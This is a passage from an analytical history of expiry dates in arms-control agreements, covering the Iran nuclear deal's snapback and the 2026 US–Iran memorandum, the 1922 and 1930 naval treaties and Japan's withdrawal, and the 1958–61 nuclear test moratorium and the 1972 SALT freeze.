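The E3's behaviour suggests that the expiry date determined when they acted. The loss of inspections gave them a good reason to act that summer regardless of the date, but they had put up with Iranian breaches for six years and offered to go on waiting if Iran met their conditions and the date moved. The approaching date forced the states enforcing the limits to act, because they would otherwise lose their main threat, whereas the usual worry about expiry dates is what the restricted state will do as its limits run out.

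Iran says that triggering snapback then obstructed an understanding it had reached with the IAEA in Cairo about resuming cooperation. If the snapback power had lasted until 2031, like the limits on enrichment level and stockpile that it was there to enforce, the E3 could have kept the threat of using it while they tested whether inspectors were really regaining access.

### Whether Resolution 2231 expired

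Governments disagree about what happened on 18 October 2025. Iran's foreign ministry declared that day that Resolution 2231 had ended on schedule and that other states must now treat Iran like any other NPT member without nuclear weapons. It also demanded that the UN remove from its website any claim that the sanctions were back (Iran Watch, *Press Statement on the Expiration of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231*, 2025). Russia had taken the same position a day earlier (reprinted by Iran Watch as *Foreign Ministry Statement on Expiration of UN Security Council Resolution 2231*, 2025), and China agreed.

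All three reject the E3's right to use snapback. Iran argues that the Europeans forfeited their rights under the deal by failing to deliver its economic benefits and keeping sanctions they should have lifted. Russia adds that a party which systematically violates an agreement cannot use its mechanisms, and that the E3 did not complete the dispute procedure before going to the Council. Iran and Russia also say that the Council never decided to restore the sanctions, and that UN officials had no authority to conclude that the sanctions had returned.

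The E3 replied in their *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025) that they had started the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020 and that the deal's coordinator had publicly acknowledged it the same day. They said that completing snapback on 28 September 2025 had cancelled paragraph 8 of Resolution 2231, which set the October end date. In their view, the resolution therefore did not expire and the Council is still responsible for the matter. The United States supported them.

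The objection that the Council took no decision is weak, because under paragraph 12 the sanctions return when the Council fails to adopt a resolution. The argument about the dispute procedure is stronger, since the E3 started the procedure in 2020 but suspended it. Iran also argued that the E3 lacked standing because they had broken their own promises under the deal. Resolution 2231 contains no test of the complaining party's conduct, and in the notification itself, E3's *Annexe à la lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (2025), each of the three governments relied on its status as a participant. But Council members had denied that status to the United States in 2020 because it had left the deal, although the resolution named it as a participant. Iran extended this reasoning to countries that had stayed in the deal, which is a large step, particularly as the Europeans kept their sanctions in 2023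 only after four years of Iranian breaches.

The Council would normally interpret its own resolutions, but its permanent members disagree with each other. Some governments therefore hold that Iran is indefinitely barred from enriching any uranium, while others hold that it is subject only to the NPT and ordinary inspections. Under either position, the limits that were to run until 2031, 2036 and 2041 have no effect. The effect on trade has been small. The European Union restored its sanctions on 29 September, but Debevoise points out that Western businesses had already cut back or ended their dealings with Iran after 2018.

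### Bargaining over the number of years

In 2026 Iran and the United States negotiated over a moratorium, under which Iran would stop enriching uranium altogether for a set period. This was stricter than the 2015 deal, which let Iran keep about 5,000 centrifuges running.

Mediators suggested a term of three years at the beginning of February, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Mediators propose framework for crucial Iran-US talks this week* (2026). At talks in Geneva, the United States demanded that Iran dismantle its three main nuclear sites and hand over its enriched uranium, under terms that would never expire. *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, 2026) reported on 26 February that Iran refused permanent limits but offered to pause enrichment for some years, or to enrich only to 1.5 percent. Two days later the United States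 and Israel attacked Iran.

When the United States and Iran met in Islamabad in April, during a ceasefire, the United States was willing to accept an end date for a halt to uranium enrichment. It asked for a moratorium of at least 20 years, and Iran offered a "single digit" number of years, according to Axios' *U.S. asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for 20 years, sources say* (2026). A few days later, Hafezi, Irish and Murphy (2026) reported in *Iran-US talks turn to interim deal amid rifts over nuclear work* that the negotiators had set aside a comprehensive settlement for the time being and were seeking a temporary memorandum. The length of the halt was one of the main disputes.

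By May, Axios' *U.S. and Iran closing in on one-page memo to end war* (2026) had reported that Iran proposed five years against the American 20. Three sources expected at least 12, and one thought 15 was likely. In June, Sanger's *U.S. and Iran Zero In on Four Nuclear Issues in Talks* (2026) reported that American officials were speaking of a halt of about 15 years. Soon afterwards, CBS News reported 15 to 20 years "in principle", according to Iran Herald's *Chance for Peace*. These figures came from unnamed people, many of them American officials with an interest in showing progress. When Trump announced that a deal was close, an Iranian source told the Fars news agency that Tehran had not approved any text.

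The length of a moratorium gave the two sides room to compromise. Iran insists that it has a right to enrich and the United States insisted that it must not, which left no obvious midpoint, but they could agree on any number of years between five and 20. A moratorium would also let Washington say that enrichment had stopped, and Tehran say that it had kept the right and was only choosing not to use it for a while. The Turkish foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, warned in April that the talks would meet a serious obstacle if enrichment became "all or nothing".

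The American negotiators also tried to fix a weakness of the 2015 timetable, which allowed some dates to move forward if Iran behaved well but had no way to delay them if it didn't. They wanted a clause that would extend the moratorium after any Iranian violation on enrichment. Once the moratorium ended, Iran could enrich to 3.67 percent again. Such a clause would give Iran less to gain from simply waiting, and governments might be readier to use it than snapback because it is a much milder penalty. It would also need a neutral judge, because Iran could fear that the moratorium would never end if the United States alone decided what counted as a violation. The reports mention no matching penalty for an American violation.

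### The Islamabad memorandum

Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a 14-paragraph memorandum on 17 June 2026. The text published by Iran Watch as *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) contains no moratorium and specifies no number of years. The two governments agreed only to "discuss the issue" of enrichment on the basis of a satisfactory framework in a final deal.

They settled more about Iran's existing uranium. They left the method of disposal to a later agreement, but at a minimum Iran would dilute the uranium on site under IAEA supervision. Iran repeated its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Until a final deal, it would keep its nuclear programme as it was, and the United States would impose no new sanctions and send no more forces to the region.

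The firmest commitments concerned the war and money. Both sides declared a permanent end to military operations. The United States was to begin issuing waivers for Iranian oil exports at once and lift its naval blockade within 30 days, and Iran was to arrange free passage for merchant ships for 60 days. Washington also promised to end all sanctions, but only on a schedule to be set in the final deal. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported that American officials read the draft as waiving sanctions but not ending them permanently.

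The governments gave themselves up to 60 days to reach the final deal, a period they could extend by mutual consent. The memorandum has no default if they neither reach a deal nor extend the period. The promise to leave the nuclear programme unchanged applied "pending the final deal", which could mean until the 60 days ran out or for as long as there was no deal. The end of the war was supposed to be permanent, so it presumably did not depend on the deadline. Article X.2 of the NPT had a similar gap, but it could not matter for the treaty's first 25 years.

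The promise to keep the programme unchanged was hard to verify. Iran had refused to let inspectors back in, so other governments did not know exactly where its uranium was or how many centrifuges it still had. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) called the memorandum "flawed but welcome" and acknowledged that it did not by itself block Iran's routes to a bomb; its value lay in restarting talks.

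### After the 60 days

The memorandum broke down well before its deadline. Disputes over the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the Gulf's oil, led to new military strikes at the end of June. On 8 July Trump said the agreement was "over". The 60 days ended in mid-August with nothing agreed, according to Ammon News' *US-Iran 60-day deadline for wider deal expires* (2026).

By then the date hardly mattered to either government. Al Bawaba's *Trump rejects extension of Iran memorandum as 60-day window expires* (2026) reported that Trump said Washington did not intend to extend the memorandum. Iran's foreign ministry said the deadline had lost its force long before, according to the Russian-language NEWSru.co.il's *МИД Ирана об истечении срока меморандума с США* (2026). However, The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires* mentioned a report on the Saudi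 channel Al Arabiya that the two sides had agreed to extend the ceasefire.

Talks resumed quietly in the autumn. Shortly after Trump's party did badly in the midterm elections, Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026) described Trump's clearest indication yet that diplomacy could avert another major round of fighting. On 10 November Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, relayed another Al Arabiya report in *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), about a Qatari and Pakistani proposal to cap Iranian enrichment at 3.67 percent, the level in the 2015 deal. Five days later Iran's foreign ministry denied holding any recent nuclear talks or planning to suspend or reduce enrichment, according to Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026).

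By 21 November the negotiations had stalled again. The United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment, according to an unnamed senior source in Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). The report mentions no end date for the guarantees. If it is accurate, Washington had moved back towards its February demand for limits that never expire, and the bargaining over five, 15 or 20 years had produced no agreement.

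### Dates when one side can leave

Netanyahu warned in 2015 that Iran could get a bomb by keeping the deal and waiting for it to expire. Nobody can now say whether he was right, because Iran's compliance while the deal was working fits either answer, and Iran abandoned the main limits years before any of them ended. Its later conduct is a poor guide to what it would have done in 2031 with a growing economy and no limits left to bargain with. Critics can point out that Iran moved close to bomb-grade uranium once it no longer felt bound, but it did this under renewed sanctions and in steps that it offered to reverse. American intelligence agencies believed that Iran wanted to be on the threshold of a weapon and had not sought the weapon itself, according to CBS News, as relayed by Iran Herald.

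The Institute for Science and International Security had expected the danger of war to rise from about year 9 of the deal, and Israel and the United States first bombed Iran's nuclear sites in year 10. This prediction needs the same caution, because the Institute had expected the nuclear programme to grow legally as the limits loosened, but it had instead grown because the deal broke down.

The dates helped cause that breakdown. Iran had accepted the limits partly because they were temporary, which was also part of why Trump withdrew from the deal.

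The episode also shows that a long term means little if one party can leave early. Iran had accepted some limits until 2031 and monitoring until 2041, but American sanctions relief depended on waivers that a president had to renew every few months, and it ended less than three years after Implementation Day.

This helps to explain why Iran resisted a 20-year moratorium. Suppose Iran thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year that Washington will abandon an agreement. The chance that the agreement survives five years is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, and the chance that it survives 20 years is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. A promise that Iran may enrich freely after year 20 is therefore worth very little to Iran. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, raised the same problem in an interview that Webindia123 relayed in November. He asked what use a deal would be if the other side broke it within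 two months and the war started again, and recalled that fighting had resumed only 15 days after the June agreement.

If Washington did leave, Iran could start enriching again, as it did after 2018, but it could not recover uranium it had sent abroad. In RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, from November, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that Iran would not send any to another country. The supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, reportedly believes that giving up the material would leave Iran more exposed to attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal* (2026). For Tehran, diluting the uranium inside Iran is safer, because even at reactor grade, most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb has already been done.

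The United States has the opposite interest, since Iran can also leave early. The physical concessions Iran made under the 2015 deal protected the United States for longer than the dates did. Iran had removed most of its centrifuges and nearly all its enriched uranium, so it could not immediately return to its earlier position when the United States left in 2018. It did not enrich to 60 percent until 2021.

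The United States also lost influence over the remaining dates by leaving early. In 2020 it could neither prolong the arms restrictions nor restore the old sanctions, and in 2025 it had to rely on three European governments to use snapback. The negotiators of the 2026 memorandum seem to have learned from 2018. Under paragraph 13, talks on the nuclear issues could start only after the United States had begun to lift the blockade, issue the oil waivers and release frozen funds, so Iran would receive some of the benefits before it made any new nuclear concession. The negotiators also agreed that a binding Security Council resolution would endorse the final deal, although the Council's unanimous endorsement of the 2015 deal had not stopped the United States from leaving it.

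## The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930: building plans as the limits ran out

The main limits on Iran collapsed years before they were due to end. The naval treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 stayed in force until 31 December 1936, the expiry date written into both. There are good records of what the Japanese, British and American navies did as that date approached.

### A freeze that fixed a ranking

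After the First World War the three largest navies, those of Britain, the United States and Japan, were all expanding. Congress had approved the biggest naval programme in American history, and Japan's parliament had voted for eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers. The Washington treaty, which France and Italy also signed, stopped this (text in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). Each party kept the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) named in the treaty and scrapped the rest. With a few exceptions, nobody could lay the keel of a new one for ten years from 12 November 1921. After that, the parties could replace ships as they reached 20 years of age, up to a total of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan (a ratio of 5:5:3), and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship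 could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches.

Japan started slightly below its ratio. It kept ten ships totaling 301,320 tons, which was 57 percent of the tonnage the United States would keep and 54 percent of Britain's.

Japanese strategists doubted that 60 percent was enough to win the battle that Japanese and American war plans expected in the Pacific. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, says that Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, therefore demanded a ban on new fortifications and naval bases in the Pacific islands. Article XIX barred the United States from strengthening its bases in the Philippines or Guam, so an American fleet sailing west would arrive weaker. Hawaii was exempt. So was Singapore, because the British part of the ban applied only east of 110° longitude. In Dingman's account,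 the fortification clause settled the bargain, and the treaty's end date plays no part in it.

Article XXIII kept the 1922 treaty in force until 31 December 1936. If no party had given notice two years before that date, the treaty would continue until two years after one did. Notice from a single party ended it for all five, and they then had to meet within a year. The treaty therefore continued by default, and 1936 was only the earliest year it could end. Later summaries often get the treaty's timing wrong. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which surveys the treaty as a precedent for AI limits, puts Japan's notice at the end of a "24-year period", but Japan gave notice a little over eleven years after the treaty took effect on 17 August 1923.

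### A cap on America or a mark of inferiority

According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Kato Tomosaburo thought the limits could work in Japan's favour because the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too. On this view, the ratio protected Japan from a country that could easily outbuild it.

Vice Admiral Kato Kanji saw the ratio as a defeat. When Japan accepted 60 percent he swore that "war with America starts today!", and after Kato Tomosaburo's death in 1923 he led a faction that wanted at least 70 percent. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada 1993) traces how this opposition to the Navy Ministry leaders who supported limitation grew through the 1920s, especially among Naval General Staff officers.

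The Washington treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and a conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on limits. Shortly before the conference opened, the American admiral Hilary Jones threatened the Japanese with an arms race backed by his country's "unlimited wealth" if they refused to accept 60 percent of the American total in these ships as well. A Japanese officer could take the threat as proof either that Japan needed the treaties or that the Americans would use them to keep Japan weak.

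### The London treaty

The London treaty of April 1930 set the totals missing from the 1922 treaty and extended the halt in battleship building to the end of 1936. Its text is in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. The table combines the limits from both treaties, in tons.

| Category | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
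|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers, guns over 6.1 inches (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

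Together the four 1930 categories gave Japan 69.75 percent of the American total, almost exactly what Kato Kanji wanted. But he also wanted 70 percent in heavy cruisers, ships that admirals on both sides thought essential in battle. The negotiators dealt with this by delaying some of the American ships. The United States expected to have 15 heavy cruisers, of 150,000 tons in all, by 1935. It agreed not to complete three more before 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively. If it built them on that schedule, at 10,000 tons each, Japan's share would be 72 percent in 1935, then 68, 64 and finally 60 percent in 1938.

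This made the compromise easier to accept in 1930 but harder to renew. Japan's position would be strongest in 1935, when the parties were due to negotiate a replacement treaty, and would weaken every year afterwards if the terms stayed the same.

The end date mattered more in securing Japan's consent in 1930 than it had in 1922. Unlike the limits in the Washington treaty, the London limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines expired automatically on 31 December 1936, and Article 23 provided that nothing in the treaty would "prejudice the attitude" of any party at the 1935 conference. Prime Minister Hamaguchi could therefore present the cruiser figures as six-year terms rather than a rank Japan had accepted permanently.

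Opponents of the 1930 treaty were still not satisfied. Hamaguchi argued that refusing to compromise would start an arms race Japan could not win. Kato Kanji, by now chief of the Naval General Staff, tried to appeal to the Emperor to block the treaty, and the navy claimed that signing it had violated the Emperor's right of supreme command, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. The Emperor backed Hamaguchi, who won final approval for the treaty that autumn. Six weeks later a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who died of the wound the following year. Over the next few years Kato's followers drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts in the navy.

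### Notice in December 1934

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the last date on which notice could end the treaty in 1936. The deadline was not very important, because a notice one month late would have prolonged the treaty by only a month.

The Japanese ambassador gave the reasons in a note delivered with the notice (Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). Japan wanted "the discontinuance of the ratio system" and the abolition or strict limitation of "aggressive war vessels". It had asked the other powers to join it in giving notice, but they had refused. It denied any plan for "naval aggrandisement".

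Japan proposed replacing the ratios with one upper limit for all navies. Saito told reporters that Japan would discard half its fleet if the United States and Britain accepted a common maximum (Papers Past's *JAPAN TO ACT*). The offer may have been sincere, but a low limit would have made the Americans and British give up far more ships than Japan, and a high one would have let Japan build up to their level. The two sides could have compromised on a percentage, but not on whether Japan should have a lower limit at all.

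The Americans did not dispute Japan's right to leave. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Hull (1934) expressed "genuine regret" but acknowledged that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. The decision had caused "great rejoicings" in Tokyo, and senior naval officers sent the news by wireless to squadron commanders (Waikato Times' *WASHINGTON TREATY* (1934)).

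The conference to negotiate a replacement for the London treaty opened in December 1935. Japan again demanded parity, the other powers again refused, and the Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936. Britain, the United States and France then signed a new treaty without Japan, to run until the end of 1942.

### What Japan prepared

By the time it gave notice, the Japanese navy had been working for months on a battleship that would break the treaty's limits if anyone built it. The fullest chronology is in Warship Projects' *Yamato class genesis* (2018), a specialist blog post that draws on the papers of the naval architect Hiraga Yuzuru:

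- In April 1934 engineers began designing guns of 46 and 51 centimetres, or about 18 and 20 inches.
- In July a designer sketched two ships, of 50,000 and 67,000 tons.
- In October the Naval General Staff ordered a design with at least eight 46-centimetre guns.
- The first official plan followed in March 1935.

Japanese designers considered 24 versions of the battleship *Yamato*, ranging from 49,000 to 68,000 tons, settled the main features by October 1935 and finished the design in March 1937, according to Navypedia. The navy laid the ship's keel at Kure on 4 November 1937, ten months after the treaty ended.

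None of this design work was a violation. The Washington treaty forbade the parties to build or acquire oversized ships and banned oversized guns on any ship, but it did not mention drawings, calculations or model tests. In 1967, Robert Kranich worried about this kind of preparation for expiry.

The parties had to report the size of each new capital ship, including its tonnage and main dimensions, but not its design. According to NavWeaps, the Japanese navy also hid the size of the new guns from the start of the programme by calling them a "special type" of 40 centimetres. The deception mattered because other navies were choosing their own guns in the same years; Britain, for example, gave its new battleships 14-inch guns.

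Cruisers are a less clear case. The *Mogami* class carried 6-inch guns, so they counted as light cruisers, of which Japan was allowed more. But Warship Projects says their designer, Fujimoto Kikuo, planned from the start to replace these with 8-inch guns. A light cruiser that the navy could quickly convert into a heavy one was legal until the navy changed the guns. Exceeding the treaty's 10,000-ton maximum was never legal, though, and the same post describes Japan's heavy cruisers as ships of "10.000+ tons". Finke writes that several parties broke the Washington treaty, some "only in spirit" and some fully, but gives no examples.

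The London treaty permitted some early building. Japan could start up to 19,200 tons of replacement submarines during the term, provided it completed no more than 12,000 tons before the treaty ended. The remaining 7,200 tons could be well advanced in the shipyards on the last day.

### What Britain and the United States prepared

Britain was ready first, having begun work on its new battleships in 1933. The navy calculated that it would have to order them by the middle of 1936 to lay them down on 1 January 1937 (Naval Gazing's *The King George V class*). On 29 July 1936 Sir Samuel Hoare, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament that the government was ordering two ships at once so that building could start "at the earliest moment permitted" (Hansard 1936). The full specifications would not be ready until October, and the price would be settled later. Hoare explained that few firms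 could still do the work after so long without battleship orders.

The shipyards laid the keels of the *King George V* and the *Prince of Wales* on 1 January 1937 (Evening Post's *TWO NEW BATTLESHIPS* (1937)). Each ship was to be 35,000 tons. In March Hoare said that Britain would lay down five such ships during 1937, a total of 175,000 tons (Papers Past's *BIGGER & FASTER*).

The United States had been building smaller ships since 1933. In 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt persuaded Congress to approve more than 100 ships and 1,000 aircraft over eight years. This would bring the navy up to its treaty limits, which earlier governments had not tried to reach. Under President Calvin Coolidge, for instance, Congress had authorized eight large cruisers but paid for only two.

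Congress was more cautious about battleships. In June 1936 it provided money for two, but only if the president found that another party to the London treaty had already started building replacements. Roosevelt (1937), in *Statement by President Roosevelt, January 8, 1937*, quoted Hoare's speech of the previous July, noted that France had laid down a battleship in December, and ordered the two American ships. The condition was meant to avoid starting a race, but in practice it tied the American programme to a British order placed five months before the limits ended.

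### Whether the date caused the rush

British Paramount News, a cinema newsreel, reported the laying of the first British keels under the title "Treaty Ends, Race Begins" (British Paramount News' *Two for Navy* (1937)). The treaty's expiry date clearly determined the day Britain started building, and it explains why the government ordered ships it had not finished designing, but it does less to explain why Britain wanted them.

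The halt in battleship building, which the London treaty had extended to the end of 1936, ended on the same night as the Washington treaty, with its ratio and its ceiling of 35,000 tons. The halt would have ended even if Japan had never given notice, and the two British ships would still have been legal replacements under the Washington rules. Britain was therefore not rushing to exceed the old limits. Twelve of its 15 battleships were over 20 years old, and Hoare wanted to replace them before other navies got too far ahead. By Roosevelt's count, France, Italy and Germany already had nine capital ships under construction. Germany belonged to neither treaty, and both treaties had left France and Italy some room to build.

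The halt had created much of the demand for new ships. Under the Washington timetable, replacement would have started at the end of 1931 and continued in stages. The London treaty postponed it for five years, which saved money during the Depression but left all three navies with ageing ships that they could start replacing on the same day. A freeze on replacing equipment tends to cause a burst of building when it ends, even among states that are not in an arms race.

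The *Yamato* is different, because Japan could not have built it while the Washington treaty lasted. The treaty's end date had a narrower effect in this case. When Japanese designers prepared battleships for a technical conference in 1929, they kept to 35,000 tons, since any ship they could start in the next few years would still be subject to the treaty. By 1934 they were designing for 1937, when Japan could be free of the treaty, though only because it chose to give notice.

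Historians mostly attribute that choice to politics in Tokyo. Dingman mainly blames Japan, and especially the admirals of Kato Kanji's faction, whom no civilian leader dared to resist. He also faults Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, for putting little effort into the 1935 conference. He argues that governments had seen warships as waste in the 1920s, but that by the mid-1930s spending on them helped to revive the economy.

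Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, argues that the treaties did endanger Japan's security by the mid-1930s, so the navy was doing its job when it opposed them. He blames a system of government, dating from the nineteenth century, that let the navy's view prevail over diplomacy. An announcement for one of his lectures, Meiji University's *Workshop with Dr. Lionel Fatton* (2017), adds that the government overreacted to a "limited American threat". These positions are compatible if the navy's task was to plan for the worst and the government's was to judge how likely it was.

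Roosevelt's building programme gives the Japanese navy's case some support. While the Americans built fewer ships than the treaties allowed, Japan's fleet was stronger relative to theirs than the treaty ratio implied. Once the Americans began building up to their limits, Japan faced the full inequality it had agreed to, and the last American heavy cruisers were still to come.

The war in China is harder to connect with the decision. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations, which made a compromise less likely. But in its note Japan complained about ratios, not China, and American diplomats treated the two subjects separately. A December 1934 telegram, published by the U.S. Department of State, distinguished Japan's legal right to end the naval treaty from its illegal breach of the Nine-Power Treaty on China.

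The dispute over rank therefore seems a better explanation than the expiry date for why Japan left the treaty, though the date seems to explain when it left. Kato Kanji's faction had objected to the ratio since 1921 and would probably have objected just as much to a treaty that ended in 1946. Without an exit in 1936, Japan would have had to break the treaty openly or accept the ratio for longer. The other powers would then have lost the two years' warning that Article XXIII gave them, which Britain and the United States used to plan their own ships.

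By giving notice, Japan also ended the parts of the treaty that had protected it. From 1937 the United States could fortify Guam and the Philippines, and only its own budget and the new treaty with Britain and France limited its shipbuilding. Japanese historians writing after the war concluded that the empire had prospered under the naval limits and grown stronger relative to its rivals.

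## American, Soviet and Russian limits with end dates, 1958 to 2026

The naval powers of the 1930s knew years ahead when their limits would end. In 1961, by contrast, the Soviet Union gave about a day's notice that it was ending a halt on nuclear tests, which by then had no end date. The freeze on missile launchers signed in 1972 and the New START treaty of 2010 did have end dates, and in both cases at least one government offered to keep observing the limits after they expired.

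### The test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

By the autumn of 1958 the United States had conducted nearly 200 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union fewer than 100, so a halt would preserve an American lead. In August President Dwight Eisenhower had offered to suspend testing for one year from the start of talks on a permanent ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own tests. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. A week later Eisenhower complained that the Soviet Union was still testing (*Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, 1958). He considered the United States released from its offer but kept to it for the time being, and the Soviet tests then stopped.

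Washington later extended its promise not to test to 31 December 1959. Moscow promised in August 1959 not to resume testing unless the Western powers did, and set no end date. As December approached, American officials were reluctant to accept another fixed period. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed and tested American weapons, said in November that any extension should be "week-to-week" and depend on the talks (Papers Past's *U.S. A-Test Ban*). Under a similar plan from the secretary of state, Christian Herter, the government would say publicly that it had no present intention of resuming tests but reserved the right to, while privately thinking one week at a time (the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting*).

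On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower announced in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the moratorium on nuclear testing would expire two days later. The United States considered itself "free to resume" testing but would announce any resumption in advance. In the meantime it would continue weapons research, development and laboratory experiments. By the next day officials were drafting a public answer to questions about how ready the country was to test again.

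Neither side tested for another 20 months after the date passed. Each had reason to avoid the blame for wrecking the talks. But either side could now end the halt with very little warning. The Americans had promised only to announce a resumption of testing beforehand, and the Soviet promise depended on what the West did. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first nuclear device in February 1960.

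At the end of August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It carried out the first test on 1 September and more than 50 by early November. One of them, on 30 October, released about 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, and remains the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States responded with a small underground test on 15 September but did not test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962.

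President John F. Kennedy said in a broadcast in March 1962 that the Soviet Union had been preparing in secret for many months to resume tests. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet bombs, gave a shorter timetable in his memoirs. Sakharov recalled that he objected when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told a meeting of weapons scientists on 10 July 1961, only seven weeks before the first explosion, that tests would resume that autumn.

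The two accounts are compatible if the laboratories had done much of the work before Khrushchev announced his decision. Seven weeks is very little time to design, build and instrument dozens of devices. Engineers had also adapted a bomber in the 1950s to carry a very large bomb, well before anyone designed the one it dropped in October 1961. But after nearly three years without a test, the laboratories would have had many untried designs even if nobody had planned a large series, so the size of the series does not show when the government decided on it.

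Most of this preparation was also as legitimate as what the Americans were doing. Both sides had promised only not to test, and Eisenhower had said openly that weapons research would continue. During the halt, scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, ran a few dozen experiments in which fissile material released a tiny amount of nuclear energy. In August 1961 a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky advised Kennedy on whether the Soviet Union might be testing secretly. It found no proof either way and no urgent need for the United States to resume testing. The panel was looking for secret tests, but the surge in Soviet testing a few weeks later came from preparation.

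The Americans were partly ready. They tested underground within two weeks, which they could hardly have done without devices and a site to hand, but they took almost eight months to begin a series in the atmosphere. Kennedy said in the same broadcast that he did not want to try another moratorium and simply stay prepared, because a free society could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might or might not happen on some unknown date. The Soviet government did not have this problem in the summer of 1961 because it chose the date.

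Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had broken its moratorium. Moscow pointed to the French tests, which it said benefited the whole NATO alliance. This was a weak excuse, since the Soviet Union had waited 18 months after the first French test. But the Americans had no treaty to cite and had themselves said they were free to resume testing. Two years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which had no end date and, unlike the comprehensive ban of 1996, allowed underground tests.

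### The launcher freeze of 1972

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty set equal limits on both sides' missile defences and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers at unequal levels and ran for five years from 3 October 1972.

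The table gives the figures that the State Department (1972) submitted to Nixon. The bomber numbers come from *Special SALT Briefing Notes*, which the White House prepared to defend the agreements and the National Security Archive published.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers before any replacements | 656 | 740 |
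| Submarine missile launchers, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |
| Heavy bombers (not limited) | about 450 | about 190 |

The United States could go above 656 submarine launchers, and the Soviet Union above 740, only by scrapping an older launcher for each new one. Total launchers would therefore stay at 1,710 for the United States and roughly 2,360 for the Soviet Union, a Soviet lead of 38 percent. The agreement also barred both sides from converting other silos for modern heavy missiles, which only the Soviet Union had.

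Most importantly, it did not limit the number of warheads. The United States was fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile deliver warheads to several targets. Its new Poseidon submarine missile could carry ten warheads. The State Department noted that the agreement did not prohibit converting silos and submarines to take the new missiles. The reference article *SALT Treaties* explains that the talks had been due to open in 1968 but started a year late. In that year the United States successfully tested MIRVs, five years ahead of the Soviet Union, and the negotiators never managed to restrict them. The Americans had proposed limits on testing and deployment, which they could observe from outside. The Soviet side wanted limits on production and deployment, but refused the inspections needed to check production.

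Each government could therefore regard itself as behind, since the Americans had fewer launchers and the Soviet Union had fewer warheads and bombers. The Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov, complained that the submarine ceilings "only partially" made up for the American advantage in overseas bases (text in Federation of American Scientists, *Interim Agreement*, 1972). He also claimed the right to more Soviet submarines if America's NATO allies built more, but the Americans rejected this claim.

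### Why Washington accepted fewer launchers

In its notes, the White House told officials to compare the freeze with what would happen without it. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have 80 to 85 modern ones within five years, carrying more than 1,000 missiles. The United States had no plans for more land-based launchers and could not compete in missile numbers until 1978. A five-year limit would stop at least part of the Soviet programme, and it "does not affect the things we are doing". But the White House acknowledged that the Soviet Union might not have intended to build more land-based missiles anyway.

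Officials also had plans for the end of the term. American programmes would "begin to mature about the time the current agreements are up for review":

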